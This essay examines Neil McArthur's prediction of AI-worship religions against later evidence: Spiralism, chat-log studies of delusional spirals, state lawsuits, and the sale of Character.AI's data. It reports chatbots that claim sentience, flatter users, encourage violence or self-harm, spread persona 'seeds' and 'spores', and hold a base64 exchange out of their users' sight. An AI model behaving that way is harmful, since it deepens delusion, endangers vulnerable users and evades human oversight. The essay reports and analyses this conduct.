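# Neil McArthur on the ethical and social risks of religions that worship AI

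## Who is Neil McArthur, and why did he expect people to worship AI?

An AI-based religion treats an AI system, or AI in general, as divine or as a source of revealed truth. In March 2023 Neil McArthur, a philosopher at the University of Manitoba in Canada, predicted that such religions would appear very soon. He expected them to endanger their followers and sometimes other people, but he thought societies should protect and even welcome them. His prediction was not about existing religions using AI, which was common by 2024. That year he told an interviewer about clergy who write sermons with AI and about Text with Jesus, an app on which users can chat with figures from the Bible.

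McArthur works on applied ethics, sexuality and intimacy with machines at the University of Manitoba, where for years he directed the Centre for Professional and Applied Ethics. McArthur (2017), in *What the heck are digisexuals?*, announced a co-edited book on robot sex and a paper with Markie Twist on people whose sexual identity centres on technology. In *Demystifying AI with artificial intelligence expert, Neil McArthur*, a University of Manitoba podcast interview from September 2024, he stated a principle that runs through this work, that others shouldn't worry about how adults live if those adults consent and know what they are consenting to. He said that societies usually stigmatise a new identity and later regret it, and that by now they ought to "skip the stigmatization stage". McArthur (2025), in *More people are considering AI lovers, and we shouldn’t judge*, took the same position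 on people who fall in love with chatbots.

His case about religion rests mainly on two short texts from March 2023, the preprint *AI Worship as a New Form of Religion* and a condensed version for general readers in The Conversation. The preprint still carries the heading "Pre-print: March 2023", and no journal appears to have published it. McArthur may have had little interest in journal publication, since he complained on the University of Manitoba podcast that journals take years over a paper while AI changes by the week. Nothing suggests that a referee checked his numbers, including one that needed checking.

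### Apparent consciousness

McArthur's argument begins with what he calls apparent consciousness, an AI's appearance of having a mind, whether or not it has one. He is discussing chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language. Recent chatbots run on large language models, which learn to produce text from vast amounts of existing text.

McArthur's example is the chat mode that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, spent two hours talking to it. McArthur quotes the output at length, including lines about being tired of rules and of the team that enforced them, and about wanting to be free, powerful and alive. Later output included declarations of love for Roose and urged him to leave his wife. McArthur calls these signs of consciousness illusory, but argues that a chatbot can have "a huge psychological impact"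 without having a mind.

Roose's own account weakens the example in one respect and strengthens it in another. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), Roose explained that the chatbot wrote the "tired" lines in response to a request. He had brought up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the psyche that people hide, and asked the chatbot to describe its own and to be as unfiltered as possible. The reply opened with a disclaimer that this was "not the real me" and only an experiment. McArthur leaves out both the request and the disclaimer, so his readers see an outburst, although Roose had set something closer to a writing exercise.

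The declaration of love is better evidence, because Roose hadn't asked for it and could not get the chatbot off the subject, although Microsoft's chief technology officer thought that the length and range of the conversation might have contributed. Roose knew that these models predict the next words in a sequence, and he had rolled his eyes at a Google engineer who believed that one was sentient. He did not think Bing was sentient either, but he still had trouble sleeping afterwards. If a chatbot can unsettle a sceptical reporter this much, it is easy to believe that it can affect a lonely or credulous user more.

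### From awe to worship

McArthur describes two ways AI could lead to religion. People may come to revere the machine or the text it produces.

Reverence for the machine starts with the belief that it is sentient, and some people already held that belief in early 2023. Google had fired the engineer, Blake Lemoine, the year before. On a Reddit forum about Bing, a user argued that the chatbot was "infinitely more self-aware than a dog". McArthur thinks it "a short step" from believing that an AI is both sentient and cleverer than most humans to believing that it is a higher being. The step looks longer than that. Most people think that dogs are sentient and that some of their colleagues are cleverer than they are, and they worship neither. So the weight falls on five traits that, in his view, chatbots share with gods and prophets:

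- intelligence beyond that of most humans, with an answer to almost any question and knowledge that seems limitless
- creativity, since a chatbot can turn out poems, music and pictures in almost any style within moments
- freedom from bodily needs such as hunger, pain and sexual desire
- guidance for people with practical or existential problems, in a tone that can seem empathetic and personal
- immortality

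McArthur says these traits together produce awe, which he considers the root of much religious experience. As an example, he cites Derek Thompson of The Atlantic, who was astonished by a short story that OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had written following Kurt Vonnegut's rules for fiction. By the time of the University of Manitoba podcast, McArthur had added mystery to his list of traits, because even the people who build these systems do not know exactly how they work.

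The traits are not equally convincing. Immortality gets three words in the preprint, and it is hard to reconcile with McArthur's own worry, a few pages later, that a company can change a chatbot without warning. The strongest part of the list is the combination he stressed on the podcast, a power that seems to know everything and also talks to you about your own problems. Others have noticed the same combination. In The New York Times' *Could AI be the next Jesus?*, the writer compares chatbots to the oracle at Delphi, a human voice for a greater intelligence, and Webb Keane speaks of "a technology for superior insights". AI doesn't have to be all-knowing to give this impression. In 2024 McArthur himself graded its humanities essays at about a B plus and called it "really bad at math". Those assessments are now out of date, but they show that he was always writing about how AI looks to its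 users.

Awe doesn't have to lead to worship. Thompson, for example, felt awe but founded no church. McArthur allows for a milder outcome, in which people revere the power of AI in general, without scripture or a particular chatbot as their god. He compares this to ecospirituality, the reverence for nature as a whole, and thinks its followers are very unlikely to seek conflict with other faiths. His list leaves out a cause that lies in the user. *From chatbots to astral intelligences*, a study of spiritual beliefs about AI in English-language online forums and videos, attributes them partly to the machines' behaviour and partly to the human tendency to detect sentient agents. If that is right, a chatbot would not need all five traits, because people are already inclined to see a mind in it.

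The other route to AI worship is through scripture. McArthur expects users to ask chatbots about God, death and the nature of reality, and to share the answers they like. He writes that "it will not be hard to assemble something like a holy text" from these answers, and he expects many such texts. At the time, ChatGPT gave a stock reply to theological questions, saying it had no personal beliefs, so McArthur asked it instead for a play about a prophet who offers a new theology. It immediately wrote one in three short acts. The prophet teaches that the divine is love and is present in every living thing. When a sceptic asks how anyone can tell this from the ramblings of a madman, the answer is that one has to experience it for oneself.

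This test quickly showed that one change of wording could get round the safeguards, the limits that designers place on a chatbot's output. It gives less support to McArthur's claim that chatbots will give "original and sophisticated" answers to such questions, because few readers of any religious background will find the prophet's message new. A play written on request is also different from a revelation, though a believer might not care about the difference.

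McArthur also argues that a chatbot might one day solicit worship "actively and aggressively". He attributes Bing's courtship of Roose to the love stories in its training text, and the same text is full of prophets and gods who recruit followers. This is a reasonable extrapolation, and the preprint mostly presents it as one. His shorter article in The Conversation is less careful. It cites the Bing episode as a case where an AI has already asked for worship or solicited followers, though the chatbot had asked for Roose's love.

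McArthur leaves truly godlike AI out of his argument. Writers such as Ray Kurzweil use the word "Singularity" for the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence so far that it becomes something like a god. McArthur accepts that this would bring a surge of worshippers, but he thinks it is too uncertain for him to say much of use about it, and he leaves it for later.

### What the new faiths would look like

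The dangers McArthur foresaw depend on the kind of religion he expected, in which believers would have direct contact with their deity, every day if they liked. As he puts it, "Everyone will be a prophet". Charles Grandison Finney, a leader of the American religious revival known as the Second Great Awakening, recalled an experience in 1821 in which he seemed to meet Jesus face to face. A worshipper of AI could have such an encounter at any hour and show other people the transcript. Entrekin (2025), in *AI-mediated mystical experiences*, goes further than McArthur and argues that conversations with chatbots can mediate genuine mystical experiences, roughly as guided meditation can. Direct contact also means that when the chatbot tells a believer to do something, there may be nobody else in the conversation to object.

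McArthur expected followers to form a community online, in groups where they would compare experiences and argue about doctrine. He thought churches and schools would come later, if at all.

McArthur predicted many conflicting doctrines and sharp disputes over which AI is truly divine, because many companies offer chatbots and a single chatbot may give different answers to different users, or to the same user on different days. He saw no natural place for priests, since nobody could claim special access to a god that anyone can message. He expected authority to work as it does on internet forums, where people gain a tenuous status by interpreting things well. Spiralism, a loose online belief system whose followers take mystical chatbot output about "spirals" and "recursion" as revelation, fits this description closely. In *Why AI resembles a charismatic religious leader*, Shipley, a scholar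 of religion, makes the compatible point that an AI can play the part of a charismatic figure without founding a church or gathering disciples.

### How many believers?

McArthur admits that the size of these religions is very difficult to estimate, and then offers two comparisons. The first is Scientology, which he credits with roughly half a million followers, without giving a source. Suppose that a billion people come to use chatbots and that 0.05% of them, one in two thousand, decide that the AI deserves worship:

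1,000,000,000 × 0.0005 = 500,000

The arithmetic is right, but the 0.05% is an illustration, not based on any survey or historical rate. The total changes in proportion to it, so one user in 200,000 would give 5,000 believers, and one in 200 would give five million. The total also includes everyone who worships any AI at all. Scientology is a single organisation with one body of doctrine, whereas McArthur's half a million would, by his own account, belong to many quarrelling sects. The available figure for an actual AI church is far smaller. Christianity Today reports that Way of the Future, which the engineer Anthony Levandowski founded in 2015 and later revived, has "a couple thousand people" by Levandowski's own count.

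McArthur also compares AI-based religions to QAnon, an American conspiracy movement that emerged online in 2017. Its core claim is that Satan-worshipping paedophiles are plotting against Donald Trump and that a coming "storm" will sweep them away. McArthur likes the parallel because QAnon is outlandish and loosely organised, and reveres a leader who does not openly endorse it. He writes that 14% of Americans are QAnon believers, "around 47 million people", and infers that the potential membership of AI-based religions is "very large indeed".

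The 47 million figure is too high for the poll McArthur relies on. The 14% comes from the Public Religion Research Institute's *Understanding QAnon's Connection to American Politics, Religion, and Media Consumption*, which reports on a survey of 5,625 adults in March 2021. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Population Under Age 18 Declined Last Decade* (2021), the country had 331.4 million people in 2020, including 258.3 million adults. Fourteen per cent of the adults is about 36 million. Getting near 47 million requires applying the percentage to the whole population, including children. In the newspaper story that McArthur cites, which The Irish Times also ran as *QAnon as popular in US as some major religions, poll finds*, the institute's founder puts the number at "more than 30 million people".

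This slip matters less because the institute's figure later rose. Religion News Service (2022) reported 16% of adults, or about 41 million, from PRRI's surveys across 2021. PRRI's *QAnon Beliefs Have Increased Since 2021* gives a share of 18% for March 2022, or some 46 million adults. McArthur's total is close to that later figure, though he didn't cite the poll it came from.

The bigger problem is that the people PRRI classed as "believers" may not have supported QAnon. PRRI gave people three statements: that Satan-worshipping paedophiles control government, media and finance; that a storm will soon sweep away the elites and restore the rightful leaders; and that patriots may have to resort to violence to save the country. It counted those who completely or mostly agreed as believers. None of the statements mentions QAnon, and a person can agree with them without joining the movement or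 even liking it. Uscinski and Enders found in *Unfounded fears about sex trafficking did not begin with QAnon* (2021) that most Americans viewed QAnon unfavourably, while exaggerated beliefs about child sex trafficking extended far beyond its supporters.

Support is much lower in polls that name QAnon. An article in The Conversation on the difficulty of measuring that support cites a YouGov poll in which 37% of registered voters had heard of QAnon and 7% of those thought its claims true, or about 2.5% of voters. *QAnon and the Politics of 2020* (2023), a scholarly chapter that reviews polls from 2018 to 2021, puts support at 5 to 8% of the public, among the lowest for any conspiracy theory that pollsters regularly ask about. PRRI considered the objection that people tend to agree with whatever a pollster reads out, but thought its statements too extreme for that to matter much. Even so, PRRI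 measured sympathy with some ideas, while McArthur needed a count of people who had taken up a faith.

QAnon also seems to have drawn on an audience that partisan media had already gathered. When PRRI controlled for party and ideology, trust in particular news sources was still by far the strongest predictor of belief, with people who most trusted far-right outlets nearly nine times as likely to be believers as those who most trusted the big broadcast networks. This is a correlation, and believing in QAnon may also lead people to trust those outlets. The worship of AI may have no such audience, and McArthur doesn't name one. The comparison supports his view that strange doctrines can spread online without a church, but it can't be used to estimate how many people will worship AI.

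## What harm could believers come to, or do to others?

The dangers McArthur described don't depend on his estimate of the number of believers, since one believer is enough to hurt someone. He feared that a chatbot would lead its followers into something dangerous, that designers who tried to correct it would cause anguish or even provoke an attack, and that rival sects would fight. People have since come to serious harm after long conversations in which a chatbot presented itself as conscious, though the best-documented cases involve individuals rather than congregations.

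### Harmful directives

McArthur thinks an AI may ask its followers to do something destructive, or followers may read such a request into what it says. He considers both hard to predict. He again cites QAnon as a precedent, because its followers have sometimes acted on their beliefs in dangerous ways offline.

Designers can train a model not to give explicitly harmful instructions, or run a second program that checks each reply and blocks the bad ones. But that program can't catch a believer's misreading of an ordinary reply. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that it is time to let go of whatever is holding her back. Most people will think of something like a dull job, but a believer who has spent weeks reading that she is chosen and her family is not may think of her family. A filter that blocked every sentence open to such a reading would block most of the advice people want. Designers can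 check whole conversations instead of single replies, and can train the model not to feed the belief in the first place, but then they have to judge which beliefs are dangerous. Filters also don't cover what believers tell each other when they interpret the AI's words.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from a chatbot. Another language model labelled the messages, and two researchers then checked by hand every message it had marked as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 82 messages in which users voiced violent thoughts about other people. The chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of these cases and encouraged the user in 33.3%. Elsewhere the paper puts encouragement at 17%, possibly by confusing the two figures, but either way the chatbots were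 very bad at discouraging violence. They did better with the 69 messages about suicide or self-harm, discouraging it a little over half the time, though in about a tenth of cases they encouraged or enabled it.

One user wrote, "She told me to kill them I will try." It is unclear from this line alone whether "she" was the chatbot or whether anyone had given such an instruction, which is the difficulty McArthur described.

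Harm may also arise in a way that McArthur missed. In many of the logged exchanges, the user raised the dangerous idea and the chatbot agreed with it, whereas McArthur pictured the AI giving the follower a command, real or imagined. Moore and colleagues found sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and endorse what they say, in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. In 37.5% of the messages, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had some grand significance. A person who hears this for months may act on a dangerous idea without being told to.

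These percentages come from conversations that had already gone badly. The participants came forward because they had been harmed, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. About four-fifths of the chats were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and has since replaced.

### Spiralism

Spiralism is the closest thing yet to the religion McArthur predicted, and Adele Lopez has examined it in detail. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2025, Lopez manually reviewed "hundreds if not thousands" of accounts, mostly on Reddit. Lopez set out to learn what chatbots were doing with users who had become psychotic, but soon decided that psychosis was the wrong label for most of the cases.

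The accounts followed a pattern that was very rare before January 2025 and became much more common at the start of April, nearly always among users of GPT-4o. A user would announce that their AI had "awakened", often with its own name, and post a long manifesto the AI had written about its consciousness. The user then posted less and less about their earlier interests. By the summer, some accounts posted almost nothing but AI-written text, including long exchanges between two chatbots whose users copied the messages back and forth.

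The chatbots' output mainly encouraged these users to spread the movement. Users posted "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out the same kind of character in other people's chatbots. Lopez tried a few on a newer model, and they worked about half the time. Users also saved "spores", files that describe a particular character so it can be restored later or moved to another company's model. Others founded forums, campaigned for AI rights or published treatises, many of them explicitly intended for the training data of future models. The 2025 post calls such projects "a very consistent development", but Lopez's March 2026 update, CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, puts them at about 30% of cases.

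None of this is the destructive command that McArthur feared. Lopez decoded a conversation that two chatbots had conducted in base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits. Their users had probably stopped following it, but even there the chatbots set out a doctrine of nonviolence, with the words "Lethality prohibited". The conversation also contained a recruitment schedule of three posts on X and one Reddit comment a day, and two Medium articles a week. Other chatbots drafted plans to replace the present civilisation, and Lopez found these plans very silly.

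Lopez concluded that psychosis was "the exception, not the rule" and that many cases were fairly benign, but judged most harmful, mainly because the chatbots reinforced false beliefs. The effects Lopez described ranged from preventing a suicide to causing one. The later article adds that chatbots push users towards mania and addiction.

A commenter on the original post asked what these false beliefs were, since the post hardly described them. The commenter argued that people who think a sentient being in trouble is asking for their help will naturally pass on its messages, and that this looks more like misguided altruism than parasitism. Describing it as infection is like describing Christianity as a text that spreads through human hosts, without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez answered that details would have exposed private individuals to hostility, and that an attempt to write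 "most instances are not harmful" had failed because it wasn't honest. Protecting people's privacy is a good reason to leave out details, but without them readers can't check the claim that most cases do harm.

The finding about psychosis has the same weakness, since nobody can diagnose a stranger from Reddit posts, especially posts written by a chatbot. Public posts also come from the most enthusiastic followers and leave out anyone who worships in private or became too ill to post. Lopez lists heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors of involvement, but gives no comparison group. The study is good evidence that the movement exists and of what its members publish, but much weaker evidence of how many members there are and how they are doing.

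McArthur was right about much of the form. Spiralism exists online, and its texts come from shared chatbot output that includes appeals for recruits. He was less right that doctrines would conflict, since Lopez found people with very different backgrounds arriving at the same themes of spirals, flames and recursion. Some were upset to find what they had thought were their own insights on other people's accounts, and suspected theft. Followers also tend to treat the AI as a partner. They call the pair a "dyad", and the chatbot is usually a lover, a friend or a brother. One pair's motto begins, "We are not gods or viruses." This is very different from worshipping the AI as a deity, although followers do take its words as revealed truth.

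### Private delusion and shared religion

Moore and colleagues use the psychiatric definition of delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". By this definition alone, a lot of ordinary religious conviction would count as delusion. One practical difference is that a religion has members who share a belief, teach it and argue about it, and who may notice when one of them stops sleeping. A person alone with a chatbot lacks that company, and in these logs the chatbot mostly agreed with the user.

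All 19 participants in the study by Moore and colleagues treated the chatbot as sentient, and in all but one log the chatbot claimed feelings or otherwise implied that it was sentient. Some of what the users said and did was plainly religious. One user talked with the chatbot about the psychedelic drug DMT and supposed discoveries in physics, then tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet who would unite figures from several religions. Another called themselves "the literal god of realness" and described waking other people up to their souls. A third asked for a ritual text that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite its safeguards, and pasted the result into one conversation after another. Of these three, only the first tried to gather a congregation.

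The harm to such people can be severe even without a diagnosis. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026), Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues interviewed nine people who said they had lost touch with reality through a chatbot. Many had started with practical tasks, such as work or writing, and drifted into emotional support or grand theories. Several came to believe that the chatbot was alive. They reported lost sleep, lost money and damaged relationships, and some had contacted outsiders about their discoveries or tried to patent them. Moore's team says it interviewed many of the same people whose logs it had read, so the two studies are not fully independent.

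OpenAI's own figures are much larger and much harder to interpret. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, which gives:

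800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000

OpenAI's figure is close to the half a million worshippers in McArthur's Scientology example, but the two numbers are unrelated. OpenAI was looking for signs of illness, whatever the user was talking about, and many of the people it counted would have been ill without a chatbot. The figure would not include a calm, healthy person who prays to ChatGPT every morning.

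Some of the 560,000 may not be ill either. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to find enough real cases, and compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 would have the disease, but a test that wrongly flagged only 1% of the healthy would raise about 10,000 false alarms. OpenAI's system must be far more selective, since it flagged only 0.07% of users in total, but the company doesn't give its error rate.

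Several US states have sued OpenAI over some of these harms. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own state's courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports their allegations that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, and that the chatbot can reinforce delusional thinking and encourage users to harm themselves or others. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the states also accuse it of helping users plan violent attacks, including mass shootings. Florida had sued in June, and its Attorney General's Office accused OpenAI of putting speed and profit ahead of safety. OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, and says that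 no system can be perfect.

These are allegations under consumer-protection law about the safety of a product, not about a religion. But the states complain of a chatbot designed to win trust by agreeing, and Moore and colleagues found the same design in the logs. The states also want courts to order changes to ChatGPT, though McArthur saw a danger in changes too.

### The designers' dilemma

Someone may act on a chatbot's dangerous output if its designers leave it alone, but changing it may silence what some users regard as a god. McArthur imagines a company suddenly blocking a chatbot from discussing theological questions after a group has built its religion on the chatbot's answers to them. He thinks this could cause "considerable anguish" and might even lead believers to violence against the designers.

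McArthur's example is Replika, an app that offers an AI companion. In February 2023 its makers stopped the chatbot from talking explicitly about sex, without warning. Users who believed they were in an intimate relationship with it were distraught, and moderators of Replika forums pinned details of suicide-prevention hotlines. McArthur reports no violence. The case shows how much a software update can hurt people who are attached to a particular character. These users did not worship the chatbot, and a believer's attachment might well be stronger.

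On 7 August 2025, OpenAI retired GPT-4o. Lopez found that many people in the spiralist communities expressed profound grief, as if a friend or lover had died. Users campaigned for the model's return with persistent complaints, which led OpenAI to restore it within days. An OpenAI employee known online as roon said that many of the pleas he received were "clearly written by 4o". OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, which prompted more protests.

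The chat logs come closer to the violence McArthur had in mind. Moore and colleagues say that participants constantly worried that "their" chatbot would be erased, and that this worry appeared to fuel delusions about the companies. One user came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees therefore had to be killed. That user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Another user, who thought an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, wrote that he would find a way to kill people there. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him. Here the study documents only talk of violence, addressed to a chatbot, and the grievance was more a lover's than a worshipper's. But it makes McArthur's speculation about violence against designers look less far-fetched than it probably did in 2023.

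McArthur says less about whether changing a chatbot might free people from their beliefs. One user quoted by CivAI had believed for six months that a chatbot might be conscious, until a newer model from another company cast doubt on its claims and the user's whole framework of belief collapsed. Another apologised publicly for earlier posts and blamed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for nearly causing their death. Designers who leave a chatbot as it is can evidently anger former believers.

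Lopez also reports that about half of the tracked accounts had stopped posting about spirals since OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025. The model's absence can't easily explain a decline that lasted for months, because OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days. Many users suspected that the restored version was weaker, and some may have lost interest.

There is better evidence that changing a model reduces bad responses. Clinicians working with OpenAI compared responses to difficult mental-health conversations and found that an updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable ones than GPT-4o. But OpenAI was assessing its own product, and the comparison didn't measure what happened to users. However, *DelusionEval* (2026), a test based on the transcripts of 18 people who had been through delusional spirals, found that current chatbots still behave in ways characteristic of such spirals.

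McArthur assumed that whoever runs the chatbot controls the god, but followers who have saved a character's description, called a spore, can try to revive the character on a rival company's model. That may ease believers' loss when a company changes its product, but it also means that the most committed believers could leave for another chatbot if a company makes its own safer.

The dilemma seems less evenly balanced than McArthur presented it. Changing a chatbot has caused grief and some frightening talk, but one of the conversations that companies failed to interrupt ended in a death.

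### Conflict between sects

McArthur thought the doctrinal disputes he expected might disrupt followers' lives and perhaps cause wider social disorder. Lopez's accounts of spiralism describe no such conflict, although Lopez wasn't looking for one. The chatbots produced doctrines and protocols that differed in detail, but they were generally cooperative about each other's claims. The complaints about stolen insights come closest to a quarrel. A few chatbots opposed spiralism, but Lopez thought they were just mirroring their users.

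Most of the friction that has appeared is with outsiders. Ordinary Reddit forums quickly shut down the floods of AI-written posts, so followers often set up their own forums. *Prompts and Prayers*, by Chereș, Groza and colleagues, also found hostility from established religion. It studied "GPTheology", the treatment of ChatGPT and similar systems as semi-divine oracles, in 2,051 posts and comments from six Reddit forums. Some Christians there described AI as demonic, or speculated that joining human brains to it could produce the Antichrist. Others argued over whether a machine could have any place in a sermon. The study has a section on clashes with traditional religion but none on clashes between groups of AI believers.

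The study by Chereș and colleagues can't show whether such clashes happen, because of how they gathered the posts. They searched for phrases such as "worship AI", "Church of AI" and "pray to AI", so religious language was bound to turn up, and they took only the highest-ranked results. A language model then reduced the texts to 7,857 short statements and helped group them into 29 clusters of similar ideas. This is a reasonable way to find themes, but it can't be used to count believers, and it mixes devotion with mockery, fear and philosophy. One commenter was "ready to serve the AI Goddess, even if it means death", which the researchers think was perhaps ironic.

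McArthur's reasoning about sects may also have a gap. Different doctrines lead to conflict when people have to share something, such as a building, a leader or a claim to sole authority, and the followers he described would share very little. Each has their own chatbot, which will usually agree with them. Followers would have more to fight about if one group came to believe that only its AI was genuine, but Spiralists mostly treat an awakening on almost any company's model as real.

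## How could those who control the AI exploit its worshippers?

Most of the AIs that people might worship belong to private companies. McArthur warned that these companies' designers can change the AI that believers worship, and might do so for their own benefit.

### Control over doctrine

A company can change a chatbot by training the model further or by putting a different model behind the same name. The quickest way is to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that users normally never see. Adding one sentence to it could change what millions of people read about God by the same afternoon. Followers could easily mistake a deliberate change for ordinary variation, because a chatbot's replies differ from day to day and there is no fixed text to check them against, as there is with a printed scripture.

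Worshippers may also see no reason to check what the AI tells them. In TechRadar's *Why some people are treating ChatGPT like a God*, Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI, says users often treat chatbots as all-knowing and may credit them with "secret wisdom". Keane and Shapiro, writing in The Spectator about chatbots that people consult as deities, or "godbots", write, "When God asks you to do something, you don't say no." Vikas Sahu founded GitaGPT, which offers advice through AI avatars of the Hindu god Krishna. In ABC News' *Need spiritual guidance?* (2026), an Associated Press story, he asks, "How could Krishna steer anyone wrong?"

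Believers may be harder to steer than this suggests. Replika and GPT-4o users quickly noticed when their chatbots changed, and many blamed the company. McArthur's fears about designers also conflict with each other. If changing a god can turn its followers violently against the designers, the designers can't count on those followers to obey the changed god. A company that wanted to exploit believers would do better to make changes too small to notice, or to leave the doctrine alone and use the trust it already had.

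### McArthur's list

McArthur expected worshippers to hand over personal data without hesitation and to be highly influenced by advertising. He thought designers could also get them to buy products, lobby for laws, vote for chosen candidates and intimidate the designers' critics. He presented all this as something designers might program "deliberately", but about half of it could happen without anyone planning it.

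The simplest way to exploit worshippers is to collect their personal data. When a believer confesses to a chatbot, the company that runs it only has to keep the record. Exploiting worshippers through advertising takes little more effort. A system that chooses advertisements based on clicks could identify users who follow any recommendation the chatbot makes, even if nobody at the company knew that these users worshipped it.

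The most obvious thing to sell believers is access to the god itself. As a small example, McArthur mentioned on the University of Manitoba podcast that only paying customers of the Text with Jesus app can talk to Satan. *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, points to "powerful financial incentives" for companies to keep making their chatbots more appealing. A company that trains a model to keep people talking may unintentionally deepen believers' devotion.

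Believers could lobby against the company's wishes or in its favor. Users campaigned unprompted for GPT-4o's return, against OpenAI's wishes. But if a government tried to restrict the chatbot, believers and the company would want the same thing, and the company might only need to tell believers about the bill to get them to lobby.

An AI would normally deliver votes or intimidate critics only by deliberate design, because someone has to choose the candidate or the target, though there may be exceptions. Keane and Shapiro report that Krishna chatbots have advised users to support India's ruling party and to kill unbelievers. A developer may have arranged the political advice, but the chatbots could also have picked it up from their training text. Intimidation seems the least likely of these abuses for a large company, because followers like to share transcripts, and a single screenshot of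 a chatbot ordering them to harass a journalist could ruin the company. It would be much harder to catch a company that recommended a product only to users whose chats showed they were devout.

Nobody has documented a company deliberately exploiting people who worship its chatbot. RAND notes that charlatans have always preyed on new converts, but it too treats exploitation by AI developers as a possibility. Outsiders can't see most conversations, so a subtle case could go unnoticed.

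### Exposure

McArthur also worried that the company that owns an AI would have chat records showing who reveres it. These records could put believers at risk even if the company wants nothing from them. He thought the information would be sensitive wherever worshippers face stigma, especially in countries that don't protect religious minorities. A company might release it, hackers might steal it, or a government might demand it. Members of persecuted faiths have often survived by worshipping in private, but someone who prays to a commercial chatbot leaves a copy of every prayer on the company's servers.

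One company can hold a lot of this material. Berkman Klein Center's *Sacred and/or Synthetic?* (2026), a notice for an event at Harvard, cites OpenAI's figure of more than 70 million requests about religion each week. Many of these are presumably homework or idle curiosity. But OpenAI already estimates how many of its users show signs of psychosis, and a similar system could look for prayer. It would wrongly flag some people, but that might not deter a government looking for heretics.

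On the University of Manitoba podcast in 2024, McArthur called privacy the biggest immediate concern about companion chatbots. He misstated the findings of a Mozilla Foundation study, saying it had looked at 18 chatbots designed for intimate relationships and found that all of them were selling or sharing data. *Happy Valentine's Day Romantic AI Chatbots Don't Have Your Privacy at Heart* covers 11 chatbots and found that all but one "may share or sell your personal data", including apps whose privacy policies were too vague for the researchers to rule it out.

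The rest of the study supports his concern. Mozilla could confirm only one app as meeting its minimum security standards, and 45% accepted weak passwords, including "1". About half did not give all users the right to delete their data. The worst finding for a religious minority may be that companies reserve the right to give information to governments or police without a court order, which Mozilla considers normal across the industry. Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Urges Public to Swipe Left on Romantic AI Chatbots* (2024) estimates that people had downloaded these apps 100 million times over the previous year. The companies may have changed their practices since then.

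### The sale of Character.AI

Chat records can also pass to a new owner when a company runs out of money. Character.AI, a service where people create and talk to AI characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its platform up for sale. The case did not concern worshippers, but the records were at least as intimate as prayers. Users had talked about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with characters posing as friends, therapists and physicians.

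A company that flagged users for worshipping its chatbot could end up selling a list of them. The planned sale of Character.AI's assets included risk scores that the company had given to users it had flagged, Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The sale also covered the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, along with IP addresses and other data, according to the California Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Forty-two attorneys general opposed the sale.

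Character.AI's privacy policy had told users, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." The opening bid came from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a firm set up the day before Character.AI chose it (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The states objected that the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data. At their urging, the court ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman to review the sale.

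The same firm won the auction, raising its bid from $10 million to more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that it is selling user data to "a data buyer". It says that Smirks and Pangs will run the service and that the data will move so that people can keep their characters and chat histories. The final terms exclude the accounts and data of users under 18. Character.AI describes the buyer as committed to its privacy standards, but doesn't say that the contract enforces this. The sale still needed court approval, with a hearing set for 7 and 8 December.

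Character.AI has a point, since many users would mind losing their characters more than a change of owner. But the buyer also gets the AI models. If the characters were gods, the buyer would acquire the believers' confessions and control over how the gods answered future ones.

### Priests and gurus

McArthur didn't expect a class of priests to arise naturally because, as he wrote in The Conversation, "no one can claim special access to divine wisdom". But anyone who can edit the model has something very close to such access. An engineer who rewrites the system prompt decides what followers will hear, and unlike a priest, he doesn't have to persuade them of anything or even let them know he exists.

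Human gurus can also build a following on a model they don't own. In 2025, Robert Edward Grant, an entrepreneur and mystic, introduced his followers to a chatbot called The Architect. Pollak, in *Spiralware*, puts Grant's Instagram following at about 700,000. Evans (2025), in *Sir Robert Edward Grant and The Architect*, dates the chatbot's creation to 12 May, while Grant was leading a tour group in Egypt. Grant says that the day before, he felt an electric shock and fell down while leading the group in prayer inside the pyramid of Khafre.

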